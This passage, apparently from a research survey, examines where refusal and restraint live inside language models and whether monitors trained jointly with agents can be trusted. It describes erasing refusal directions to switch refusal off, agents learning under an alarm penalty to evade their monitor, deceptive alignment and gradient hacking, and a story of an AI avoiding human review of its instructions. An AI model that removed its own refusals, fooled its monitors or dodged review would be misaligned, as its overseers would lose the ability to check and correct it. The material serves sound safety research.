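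Replacing the output of a single attention or feed-forward block had very little effect. Replacing blocks in groups of six layers had more. The results suggested that, roughly, early feed-forward blocks in the 18-layer model process the harmful word, middle layers carry the information to the end of the prompt and write the refusal direction, and late feed-forward blocks turn it into a response. Several attention blocks wrote against the refusal direction. Tan concedes that groups this large probably do much besides produce refusals.

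Eight heads in the middle layers at first seemed a better candidate. They attended strongly from the end of the prompt to the harmful word, and replacing all eight removed 90% of the difference in refusal score. The model then began writing the bomb manual, or at least a list of materials. But when Tan replaced the same heads on a larger and more varied set of prompts, the model refused as often as before. The eight heads seem to matter when the harmful word comes last, while other components produce the refusal in other prompts.

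This was a short project on a small model with a handful of hand-written prompts, so its failure to find a circuit is weak evidence that none exists. The failure of the eight heads on varied prompts is more informative, because it shows that testing on narrow prompts can make components look like restrainers when they don't play that role in general.

One of Tan's own experiments supports the obvious reply. Tan forced the strength of the refusal direction at layer 10 to various values between 0 and 12, and the refusal score rose smoothly with it. Left alone, the strength was about 4 on harmless prompts and 11 on harmful ones, and clear refusals began at around 6. So many components write the signal, and yet its total strength largely controls what the model does. This is the distributed row of the table. (The control is incomplete. At the same forced strength, harmful prompts still got different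 scores from harmless ones.)

Since this report counts a direction as a component, the result can be read as support for separable restrainers. It also fits the view that restraint is spread out, with the direction serving only as a convenient place to control it. The choice of description matters less than the purpose. Controlling the direction is enough to switch refusal off, but predicting whether a model will refuse an unfamiliar kind of request requires knowing what causes each of the many contributing components to write to the direction. Tan's results on eight heads suggest that these causes vary with something as superficial as word order.

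### Spares and near-spares

The refusal direction also tends to return after an experimenter erases it at one layer. Tan found that it returned almost to its original strength after erasure at layer 5, and that later erasures left fewer layers in which it could recover. This recovery does not require a backup. The middle layers of this model write most of the direction, so there is little to erase at layer 5, and the later layers would add their share anyway. A distributed mechanism with no backup would therefore also survive the loss of one early layer. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, so no later layer could restore it.

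Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) give better evidence of real redundancy in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They searched small Gemma and Llama chat models for minimal sets of sparse autoencoder features whose removal turns a refusal into compliance. They found signs that some features stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones, as part B does in the redundant row.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue for redundancy using evidence from model weights. They used two standard methods to score how much each row of a weight matrix pushes a model towards complying with harmful requests, then set the top-scoring rows to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime rose from at most 49% to between 82% and 95%. Zeroing the same number of random rows in the same layers did not have a comparable effect. Yet the two methods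 picked largely different rows, and of all the rows picked by at least one method, only 3% to 6% were picked by both.

This shows that there are many ways to make a model refuse more. It is less clear that refusal itself is located in many parts of the network, because the rows that Eswar and colleagues removed favoured compliance. They acknowledge that they did not test whether any set of rows is necessary. The edits were also fairly imprecise, since the edited models lost 22 to 34 percentage points on grade-school mathematics problems and refused far more of the harmless requests in a test of overcaution.

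At least one result points away from redundancy. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports that removing a single feature can collapse refusal in Gemma 2 2B, which could not happen if another feature always took over. Restoring a feature is much less effective. On 182 altered prompts, returning one feature to its strength on the original refused prompt restored refusal on only 27. A feature can therefore be necessary for refusal without being sufficient. The distributed model in the table would behave this way if its threshold were 10 instead of 5, because all ten parts would be necessary and no single part would be sufficient. Whether a distributed mechanism looks robust or fragile depends on how far the signal is above the threshold, which will vary by prompt.

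### More than one kind of refusal

Models also refuse for different reasons. They turn down requests for weapons, requests too vague to answer, and questions that assume they have a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 such categories of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' refusal directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and it was close to 0 for some pairs.

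Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones was much the same for each direction, which the paper describes as a single control knob. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. Those from the categories about human experiences led to refusals that stress being a machine, while safety directions led to refusals that mention harm or the law.

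Removing directions produced a third pattern. In Gemma, removing the best single direction overturned 14.1% of refusals of prompts that warranted refusal, and removing most of the others overturned fewer than 5%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all the categories overturned 81.1%. The mixed direction also did best in Llama (69.5%, against 39.1% for the best single direction) and in Qwen (87.1% against 73.5%). The paper also reports that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% it overturned in Gemma in this comparison. The ranking is therefore probably more reliable than the percentages.

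Steering and removal look contradictory, but a little geometry shows that both could come from one shared signal. Suppose the model has a single true refusal direction, and an experimenter uses another at an angle $\theta$ to it. Adding the experimenter's direction with strength $\alpha$ moves the true signal by $\alpha\cos\theta$. Projecting it out of a true signal of strength $m$ leaves

$$m - m\cos^2\theta = m\sin^2\theta$$

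At 60 degrees, steering still works but needs twice the strength, while removal leaves 75% of the signal in place. So neither the fact that 11 different directions all steer refusal nor the poor results from removing them one at a time shows that there is more than one mechanism. The success of the mixed direction is evidence for a large shared component. The paper also finds a core of sparse autoencoder features that recur across categories, plus others tied to particular subjects or styles.

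Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, make the most direct case for two separate circuits. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions), again in Gemma 2 9B. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Before any intervention, the model refused every request of both kinds.

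| Removed at layer 20 | Harmful requests refused | System-prompt requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| 250 features aligned with harm | 55% | 100% |
| 250 features aligned with self-reference | 95% | 35% |

This result matches the "multiple" row of the table. It would also occur if two detectors fed a single shared refuser and the experimenter had disabled one detector. To choose between these explanations, Khindkar and Povarova repeated the removal at layers 9 and 31. The self-reference features had some effect from layer 9 onwards, and the harm features only from layer 20. The researchers take this as evidence for two circuits.

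That inference is shaky because two detectors could easily form at different depths and still feed the same refusal component. At layer 31, removing the harm features also weakened refusals about the system prompt, as would be expected if both kinds of refusal shared a final stage. The experiment was also small, covering 20 prompts of each kind and 3 of the model's 42 layers. Removing the self-reference features mostly changed the model's response from refusing outright to dodging the question, so it revealed little more than before. The experiment gives decent evidence of separate detectors but doesn't establish how many refusal components there are.

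There is also some doubt about what the shared control point does. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied questions that a small Qwen model could not answer correctly. Three methods of finding a refusal direction gave directions 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the model's activations along any of them replaced most invented answers with the opening of a refusal, but only about a third of those openings became refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same opening, without changing its activations, led to refusals equally often. In this model, then, the control point determines the first words, and whether a refusal follows depends on the rest of the network.

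For agents, it matters whether the same restraint covers what a model says and what it does. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing a common refusal direction by increasing amounts and comparing refusals in conversation with refusals when the model works through software tools. In every model where both kinds of refusal eventually broke down, the tool-based refusals did so first. Either a single signal with a smaller safety margin for actions or a second mechanism that protects only conversation would explain this.

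### How the fine-tuning method changes the location

If refusal belonged to a definite part of a network, one might expect developers who teach refusal to the same base model to end up with roughly the same part. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested this on three base models with three fine-tuning methods. The first has the model imitate good responses, the second adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe, and the third trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers then patched individual heads and feed-forward blocks to measure how much each contributes to refusal. Components that promote refusal get positive scores, and those that work against it get negative ones.

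| Base model | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Better and worse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Head 25 in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | Feed-forward block 31 dominates (+0.90) | Spread over feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma 2 9B | Similar for all tested components | Feed-forward blocks 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Similar for all tested components |
| Qwen3 8B | Late feed-forward blocks promote refusal | Feed-forward block 31 opposes it (−0.36) | Feed-forward block 32 promotes it (+0.48) |

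The results are mixed, and whether restraint is spread out or concentrated may be a property of the particular trained model rather than of neural networks in general. Imitation left Gemma with an even spread, in which every tested component had an effect between 0.24 and 0.47, and steering one of its heads towards refusal barely reduced harmful answers. In Llama, the same method left one head with the dominant effect, and that head suppresses refusal. Minsky thought some parts of a mind would have to restrain other restraints in this way.

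Some of the differences may not come from the training method. The pairs came from a different selection of prompts, so the data changed too. The methods also differed in how well they worked. On one set of harmful requests, Llama gave harmful answers 34.3% of the time after imitation, 6.7% after imitation with reasoning, and 1.2% after training on pairs. In Gemma, the ranking of components after imitation or pair training was unstable when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts. The comparison between imitation with and without reasoning is cleaner because both used the same prompts, and the components with the largest effects still changed in all three base models.

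## The case against relying on a monitor trained together with the agent

If the fine-tuning method helps determine where a model's restraint ends up, training partly shapes that restraint. Researchers who distrust jointly trained monitors worry that rewarding an agent for results may also weaken any part of it that interferes with achieving them. Whether this happens depends on which weights the training changes and in what direction.

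### Three training regimes

Let $\theta$ be the agent's weights and $\phi$ the monitor's. Developers can train the two in three ways:

- Frozen agent: only $\phi$ changes. Developers collect good and bad behaviour from a finished agent and train the monitor to tell them apart.
- Shared accuracy: $\theta$ and $\phi$ both change to make the monitor more accurate. The agent may become easier to read, because any change to $\theta$ that separates good cases from bad ones more clearly reduces the monitor's errors.
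- Alarm penalty: $\theta$ changes to avoid setting off the monitor. The agent may stop acting badly, or it may go on acting badly in a way that the monitor misses.

If $L_{\text{task}}$ is the agent's error on its task, $L_{\text{mon}}$ the monitor's error, $R$ the agent's reward and $A$ the rate of alarms, the regimes that change $\theta$ are

$$\text{shared accuracy:}\quad \min_{\theta,\phi}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda L_{\text{mon}}(\theta,\phi)$$

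$$\text{alarm penalty:}\quad \max_{\theta}\; R(\theta) - c\,A(\theta,\phi)$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ set how much the monitor counts. The monitor affects $\theta$ in both, but in opposite ways. Shared accuracy rewards the agent's weights for making bad acts visible, and the alarm penalty rewards them for making alarms rare.

Developers can also start training an agent against its monitor without meaning to. If they train a probe on a frozen agent and later use the probe's alarms as a penalty in the agent's training, the agent's weights start adapting to the probe. The problem is worse if the monitor and agent share weights, because training can then lower the alarm rate by changing the monitor itself.

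### A worked example of the alarm penalty

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for a bad act, loses 2 if the monitor raises an alarm, and gets 0 for acting well, which never causes an alarm. If the monitor catches a bad act with probability $p$, the act's expected reward is $1 - 2p$. This is zero at $p = 0.5$, so the penalty deters the agent only when $p$ is higher. For example, the expected reward is −0.8 at $p = 0.9$ but +0.4 at $p = 0.3$.

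This would be reassuring if $p$ were fixed at 0.9, but training can change it. Let $q$ be the share of occasions on which the agent acts badly. Its average reward $J$ and the slopes that training follows are

$$J = q(1 - 2p), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 1 - 2p, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = -2q$$

At $p = 0.9$, the first slope is negative, so training makes bad acts rarer, as the developers intended. The second slope is negative whenever the agent acts badly, so training also makes the alarm less sensitive. Whether the bad acts stop depends on which change happens faster. If $q$ and $p$ move at rates equal to their slopes, the bad acts stop only if $q$ starts below $p - 0.5$, which is 0.4 here.

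| Bad acts at the start | Speed of learning to evade | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Same as learning to behave | Bad acts stop while the alarm still catches 85% |
| 50% | Same as learning to behave | Bad acts fall to 30%, then rise to 100%; the alarm falls to 0% |
| 50% | A quarter as fast | Bad acts stop while the alarm still catches 81% |

Developers who stopped training partway through the second case would see bad behaviour falling and might think the penalty was working. The alarm rate would not reveal the problem, since it falls in all three cases. The example also suggests that an alarm penalty is fairly safe when the agent rarely acts badly to begin with and evasion is hard to learn. The theory does not determine how hard evasion is for a real network.

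### Two reporters with the same score

Rewarding the agent and the monitor together for the monitor's accuracy avoids pressuring the agent to hide, but training can only reward a monitor for being right on cases where somebody knows the answer. Even a monitor trained on a frozen agent can have this weakness.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond. A predictor takes a camera image and a plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. The AI then picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera, can also produce a good-looking video. The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, or it could not predict the video correctly.

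One remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that shares most of the predictor's computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple situations in which they are confident of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ when a theft is too clever for people to notice, which is when the developers need the reporter most. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

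Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for penalties that would favour the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. For each penalty, they tried to construct a case in which it fails.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Simulating a person takes a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor is so large that translation is more complex |
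| Computing time | The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences | The training questions need little human reasoning |
| Use of the predictor's last stages | The theft comes before the final image in the computation | The predictor can tell early on that people will be fooled |
| Working with many predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor | The simulator checks for the expected predictor and answers nonsense for any other |
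| Inconsistent answers | True answers fit together | The simulator finds answers that pass every human check of consistency |

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up on other people's proposals, rejects another idea for a similar reason. The idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator mostly ignores that state. But a bad reporter could use the state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the video.

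These failures do not show that gradient descent would find the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it breaks, however unlikely, and their cases assume a much tidier predictor than any real network. They considered the computing-time penalty promising enough to leave open, and Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

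Sharing weights between the reporter and the predictor should let the reporter learn from fewer examples. However, Christiano and colleagues warn that it might bias training towards a reporter that imitates people, and they would rather not gain efficiency that way. Freezing the agent removes the training pressure on the predictor, but the reporter could still learn either to answer accurately or to imitate people, since the labels still come from people who can be fooled.

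### Agents with objectives of their own

So far the agent has been something that training pushes around. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask what changes if the trained network itself searches for plans that score well on some objective. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. The training process is the base optimizer, and the score it uses is the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. The network's own objective is the mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. If the network finds the best policy $\pi$ for its objective, then

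$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\right], \qquad \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Training evaluates the agent's policy, not its mesa-objective. For example, an agent might be trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well as long as every door is red. This is similar to the reporter problem, but it concerns the agent's objectives instead of the reporter's answers.

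It becomes more troubling if the agent can also represent the fact that it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues describe a small grid in which training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, while the agent's own objective is to reach corner B. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after the first two. An agent that goes to B at once gets there a single time, because training then changes its objective to A. An agent that goes to A twice keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three episodes. The paper calls this deceptive alignment and gives three conditions for it:

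- The agent has an objective that extends across changes to its weights.
- It has some model of what training selects for.
- It expects the threat of modification to end.

In the worked example, the pressure on the alarm was $-2q$, which vanishes once the agent stops acting badly. An agent that behaves perfectly in training for the wrong reasons also has $q = 0$, so training neither erodes nor maintains a monitor trained with it. Hubinger and colleagues expect the agent's mesa-objective to stay much the same at this stage, apart from random drift and any pressure towards simpler or faster networks. The same drift and pressure would act on an unused monitor and could gradually remove it.

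One response is to select agents by their internal workings as well as their behaviour, which amounts to an alarm penalty whose monitor reads activations. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the selection process might have to be better at finding problems than the agent is at hiding them, and that if developers train something to find the problems, the same question arises about that. They are more hopeful about a part trained only to predict the base objective, alongside a hand-written planning procedure. Training would reward that part for accurate predictions even when an inaccurate one would have led to a better policy. That is a good argument for giving a monitor its own training signal, though the part could still be wrong in situations unlike its training data.

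It is hard to say how much of this applies to existing agents. Hubinger and colleagues reported no experiments, and they wrote in 2019 that the machine-learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. The Sokoban networks do plan, but they don't choose among complete plans, so they fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer only loosely. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running an optimising algorithm, not a small agent hidden inside it. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a network's monitor would work against the network's own objective, not a reason to expect a good monitor and a bad planner in the same network.

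### Parts that work at cross purposes

*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an agent whose parts have separate goals. One part forms accurate beliefs, and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may do better by corrupting the beliefs than by improving the world. A monitor is in the same position as the belief-forming part whenever the agent's reward depends on the monitor's verdict.

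Demski and Garrabrant argue that it is hard to ask a part of a system to do something without also rewarding it for convincing the rest of the system that it has done it. The alarm penalty has this flaw, since the reward depends on the alarm and not on the bad act. They reach this difficulty by treating the parts as little agents, which they admit isn't particularly realistic, but the difficulty doesn't depend on that assumption.

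They also ask that a design be robust to relative scale, meaning it should not depend on its parts being similarly powerful. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network produces fake examples and another learns to detect them. Training can fail when either gets too strong, because the other then has nothing useful to learn from. Developers who alternate between penalising an agent and retraining its monitor face a similar risk. Joint training may have an advantage here, because a monitor that shares the agent's layers gets better representations whenever the agent does, while a small separate monitor can fall behind.

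The essay's general advice is to build a unified system whose parts don't work against each other, and not to rely on outsmarting an intelligent part without a strong account of why that is always possible. This advice also counts against separately trained monitors. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may be manageable for parts that people design completely, and much harder for parts found by searching through many possibilities, as the parts of neural networks are.

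Testing gives limited protection. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and printing 0 is a catastrophe. Some programs of length $L$ print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. To be certain that a given program never will, an observer who can't read the code has to wait as long as the slowest of these, and that time grows faster with $L$ than any computable function. Limiting the program's computing time doesn't remove the problem. This is the worst case among all possible programs, and training doesn't pick programs at random. Researchers can also partly read networks, using the methods described earlier. Still, it explains why a monitor's clean record in training is poor evidence about a rare, high-stakes situation.

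A monitor that stays outside the learner can also become less effective when the learner understands how it works. *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (Byrnes, 2020) describes a design in which a fixed layer watches a learning system as it runs and steers it with rewards. Byrnes thinks the human brain is built roughly like this, with older regions steering the neocortex. People know some of what steers them and plan around it. Someone who expects to become addicted to a drug may refuse to try it, so any steering that depends on their trying it first fails. Byrnes suggests that steering might work better if it responded to what the learner is considering and not only to what it does.

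A commenter objected that a steered learner would try to remove the steering. Byrnes replied that a learner with suitable motives might accept it. That is true, but safety then depends on having already given the learner those motives. Byrnes also expects the part that interprets rewards and the part that chooses actions to need the same model of the world, and would rather merge the two parts. A monitor without access to such a model might not understand the plans it is supposed to judge.

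### Working around a learned restraint

A learned restraint may also fail without anything weakening it. Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, tells a story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it has developed internal mechanisms that detect the beginnings of deceptive thoughts and shut them down. These are censors in Minsky's sense. The story then goes roughly as follows:

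1. The AI finds that long instructions lead to long delays. The cause is that people are reviewing them, but the censors block thoughts about review because such thoughts often lead to deception.
2. A general habit of investigating obstacles keeps the AI working on the delays. It finds that they depend on the length and novelty of the instructions and on which operators are present, and then the censors interrupt it again.
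3. A process that looks for stuck reasoning treats the interruption as a fault. It translates the problem into an abstract graph, with nodes for operators and weights for how carefully each one checks.
4. An ordinary search of the graph finds a solution, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen small requests first. The AI has found a way to avoid human review without a single thought that the censors recognise.

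The censors still work as well as they did at the beginning, but they have never operated on graphs. Extending them to graphs might harm the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic, so training would work against this. Soares argues that if deceiving the operators would serve the AI's aims, that is a fact about the world, and general problem-solving is good at finding and using such facts. He concludes that deception isn't a property of particular thoughts that training can remove. Minsky similarly observed that a censor that acts earlier must recognise more routes, but here the AI also keeps inventing new ones.

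*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* further argues that if a search procedure finds a deceptive plan simply by connecting actions to success, no monitor that looks for deceptive thinking will detect it. A monitor would have to evaluate what the actions would do in the world.

Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect real AIs to think this way. Mark Xu, one of the three people behind the diamond example, asked why an AI whose censors block one route would turn to something as exotic as a graph before trying something more mundane. Soares agreed that this was a fair question, but it only slightly weakens the argument, because a mundane detour would also get around the censors. Xu also said that most people who want to train AIs not to deceive would train them to report their internal workings faithfully, not just punish deception. Soares replied that honest reporting might also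 fail to keep up as the AI becomes more capable.

A probe trained separately on examples of deceptive thinking would also miss the graph, so the story doesn't show that a separately trained monitor would do better. However, each false alarm from a restraint inside the agent worsens the result on some legitimate task, so training keeps the range of cases that trigger it narrow. A separate monitor that only sends cases to a person can be set to trigger more easily without reducing the agent's abilities.

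Soares thinks developers could avoid this problem either by building an AI that really would achieve nothing by deceiving its operators, or by keeping its patterns of thought from ever combining in a way that exploits deception. He thinks the second approach would require understanding the AI's mind far better than people expect.

### When training strengthens a self-check

An obvious objection is that agents benefit from noticing their own errors. An agent that catches a bug before submitting its code earns more reward than one that doesn't, so ordinary training should make it better at catching bugs. GPT-2's copy-suppression head may be a small example, since the model predicts better with it than without it. Even in Soares's story, the AI has a process that notices when its reasoning is stuck, presumably because this helps it solve problems.

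The worked example can include this. Let $v$ be what the agent gets if the monitor misses an event, $w$ what it gets if the monitor catches it, and $q$ how often the event occurs. The pressure on the monitor's sensitivity is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = q(w - v)$$

For the bad act, $v = 1$ and $w = -1$, so the pressure is $-2q$ and training weakens the monitor. Suppose an honest mistake has a payoff of $v = -1$ if it goes unnoticed and $w = 0$ if the agent catches and corrects it. The pressure is then $+q$, and training strengthens the monitor.

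If the agent uses one detector for both mistakes and bad acts, frequent mistakes can keep training from weakening it. With mistakes in 20% of tasks and bad acts in 5%, the total pressure is $0.2 - 0.1 = +0.1$, and the detector improves. At 10% bad acts, the two effects cancel. However, a network can learn to treat the two cases differently, detecting mistakes while missing bad acts that are rewarded. This would look like leniency towards its own actions, which researchers have tried to measure.

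There is a fairly good case for relying on a jointly trained monitor to catch errors that also reduce the agent's reward. The case is weakest for acts that increase the reward but that the developers would forbid. Developers can change the agent's incentives by rewarding it for reporting such acts, but only for acts they can recognise themselves.

### Whether part of a network can protect itself from training

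Another reply concerns the more alarming scenarios, in which a misaligned part of a network survives because it resists being changed. People call this gradient hacking. One imagined mechanism uses two subnetworks that each output 1 while the agent's objective is intact and 0 once training has altered it. The agent's performance depends on the product of the two outputs, $r = ab$, so altering the objective ruins performance. The slopes are

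$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial a} = b, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial b} = a$$

When both outputs are 0, both slopes are also 0, so gradient descent has no information about how to repair either subnetwork. Changing only one output doesn't help, because the other still makes the product 0.

There are several reasons to doubt that such a mechanism could last. Gradient descent can still change the part that multiplies the outputs. The outputs also have to get from 1 to 0. If they pass through 0.9, both slopes are 0.9, and training pushes the outputs back up, which makes the subnetworks less sensitive to changes in the objective. If they jump to 0 in a single step, training will tend to bounce back and forth across the threshold and gradually degrade the mechanism, or settle just short of the threshold. An agent would also need very fine control over its own weights to set this up. One possible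 reply is that computers store numbers in discrete steps, so the outputs could skip the values in between. These arguments are speculative, but on balance they suggest that gradient descent leaves subnetworks little room to protect themselves.

Even if a misaligned subnetwork can't shield its weights from the gradient, deceptive alignment would still be possible, because an agent that behaves well throughout training has no need to resist the gradient. A restraining component would also be unable to shield its weights when training penalizes alarms. Only the developers can protect it, by leaving its weights out of the update, and even then the rest of the agent can learn to get around it.

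## The case for designing the restraint as a separate part

A restraining component is easiest to leave out of an agent's training if it is a separate part from the start. Some researchers therefore propose designing a part, or at least a rule, for restraining the agent, and deciding in advance what that part or rule reads and can block. Some of their proposals concern brain-like AIs that nobody has built, while others have run on game-playing agents and robots.

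### A veto for every part of a plan

Byrnes, who thinks that older regions of the brain steer the neocortex, has also proposed a way to make a brain-like AI cautious. Such an AI would assemble each plan from smaller pieces, much as a person's plan to put on a sock combines movements of the hand and foot with a belief about which drawer the sock is in. Even if the plan is new, its pieces are familiar, and the AI stores a predicted reward for each. To judge the plan, it has to combine these predictions into a single number.

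How the AI combines the predicted rewards for the pieces of a plan determines how cautious it is. Suppose a plan has three pieces with predicted rewards of +8, +5 and −6, and doing nothing scores 0. An AI that takes the average scores the plan at about +2.3 and goes ahead, while one that takes the minimum scores it at −6 and does nothing. Taking the minimum lets any one piece block the plan, so a plan is attractive only if none of the AI's learned intuitions counts against it. Byrnes has in mind strange plans that some of an AI's values strongly favour and others strongly oppose.

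A milder version keeps the average but adds a detector for internal conflict, which fires when one plan contains both a very high and a very low prediction. Developers could then pause the AI, suppress each side of the conflict in turn, see what the AI thinks of next, and reinforce the side they prefer.

In both versions the objections come from the AI's own learned predictions, and the designers supply only the rule that makes those predictions count against a plan. If no piece of the plan has a bad association, no objection arises. Byrnes also suspects that brains adjust the predictions for pieces that occur together so that they agree more closely. He expects, but is not certain, that the proposal would still work, though this adjustment could weaken an objection the longer the AI considers a plan.

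The veto rule also needs a safe default for when every plan is vetoed. Doing nothing is usually fine for an assistant that can ask its user a question, but it is a poor default for a car in the fast lane.

### What vetoes cost

An AI with too many vetoes may never act. Suppose 50 valuers check each plan, and each wrongly objects to 5% of good plans, independently of the others. The chance that a good plan gets past all of them is

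$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8%. To let 90% of good plans through, each valuer would have to keep its false objections to about 0.2%.

The designers could instead require several objections before blocking a plan, but more bad plans would then get through. Suppose only 3 of the 50 valuers can recognise the harm in a bad plan. Each of those three objects with probability 90%, and each of the other 47 objects with the usual probability of 5%.

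| Objections needed to block a plan | Good plans that pass | Chance of blocking the bad plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 76% | 84% |
| 6 | 96% | 36% |

Requiring more objections to reject a plan keeps the good plans from being blocked, but it loses much of the benefit of specialised valuers, because a danger that only a few of them can detect then has little effect on the decision.

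The 8% figure depends heavily on the valuers making their mistakes independently. If they all made their mistakes on the same plans, 95% of good plans would pass even with individual vetoes. For real valuers that learned from the same experience, the pass rate would probably be somewhere between 8% and 95%. An agent can also keep proposing plans until one passes, which takes about 13 good plans on average if the mistakes are independent. But searching for a plan that no valuer vetoes also selects for plans whose harm no valuer detects. The AI in Soares's story got past its censors in much this way.

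### Committees that trade away their vetoes

Vetoes also raise a theoretical question about whether the resulting agent is coherent. Theories of rational choice usually describe an agent by a utility function, a single score that ranks every outcome. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, considered an agent made up of several members, each with its own utility function $u_i$. The agent moves from outcome $A$ to outcome $B$ only if no member loses by it:

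$$u_i(B) \ge u_i(A) \quad \text{for every member } i$$

In Wentworth's example, one committee member cares only about having pepperoni on a pizza and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee keeps whichever pizza it has, refusing to swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Its preferences are incomplete, because it neither ranks one pizza above the other nor is indifferent between them. No utility function captures these preferences, yet nobody can drain the committee's money by leading it through a cycle of paid swaps. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles.

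This suggests that an agent could include a part with a veto without being irrational. One commenter on *Why Subagents?* proposed a committee member that vetoes any plan that involves stopping people from reaching the off switch. Another replied that somebody would still have to write that member a utility function that really favours leaving the switch alone. The discussion also showed that vetoes only protect the status quo. For example, if a committee choosing between pizzas doesn't have one yet, its preferences don't determine which one it picks.

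Wentworth later changed his mind. He and a co-author argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that members with vetoes can all do better by giving some of them up. They imagine two people sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Suppose they have mushroom and can only swap mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they are stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. If each gives up one veto, they reach pepperoni and both gain a point.

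If the second swap comes up more often than the first, a simple deal could be unfair to David, who would lose too much anchovy. Randomising solves this. If there are 100 chances to make the first swap and 200 to make the second, John always gives way and David gives way at random half the time. The committee has anchovy as often as before, and the only change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that a committee has an incentive to make such contracts until it behaves like a single agent with a single utility function. If they are right, the committee's vetoes are unstable. They wrote the essay partly in response to Elliott Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to design agents that don't resist being shut down.

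The argument has several weak points. It assumes that the members can make binding agreements and expect the same offers. It also assumes that they ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign contracts, a mismatch acknowledged in the paper. Each contract must benefit every member by that member's own standards, so a member that cares only about the off switch would agree only if the switch remained at least as available on average. Others object that an agent can have incomplete preferences without containing a committee, and that such an agent can always avoid doing worse by its own standards if it follows a suitable rule for making a series of choices.

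Wentworth and his co-author mention that training, rather than the members themselves, could complete the preferences. This is the more practical worry, because gradient descent can do this without any contract between the members. A designed veto faces the same pressure as an alarm under the alarm penalty, unless the developers keep the veto out of the update.

### How people might manage their own subprocesses

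Human minds may offer a precedent for designed restraint. A person who wants caffeine decides on coffee and starts working out how to get some. If the coffee machine is broken, the person can switch to tea, and the process that was pursuing coffee doesn't resist being stopped. One argument is that minds would be constantly disrupted if their subprocesses pursued goals without limits, so brains should have learned general ways to start a subprocess within boundaries, check on it and shut it down.

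Supporters of this argument also say that closely managed processes seem weaker, because blocking a few bad options usually blocks many useful lines of thought too. They suggest that it may be better to choose processes inclined to cooperate and then leave them alone. The argument rests on introspection and observation of people, and nobody has identified the supposed controls in the brain. It makes managed subprocesses plausible, but it is weak evidence about what would work in a neural network.

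### Blockers that imitate a person

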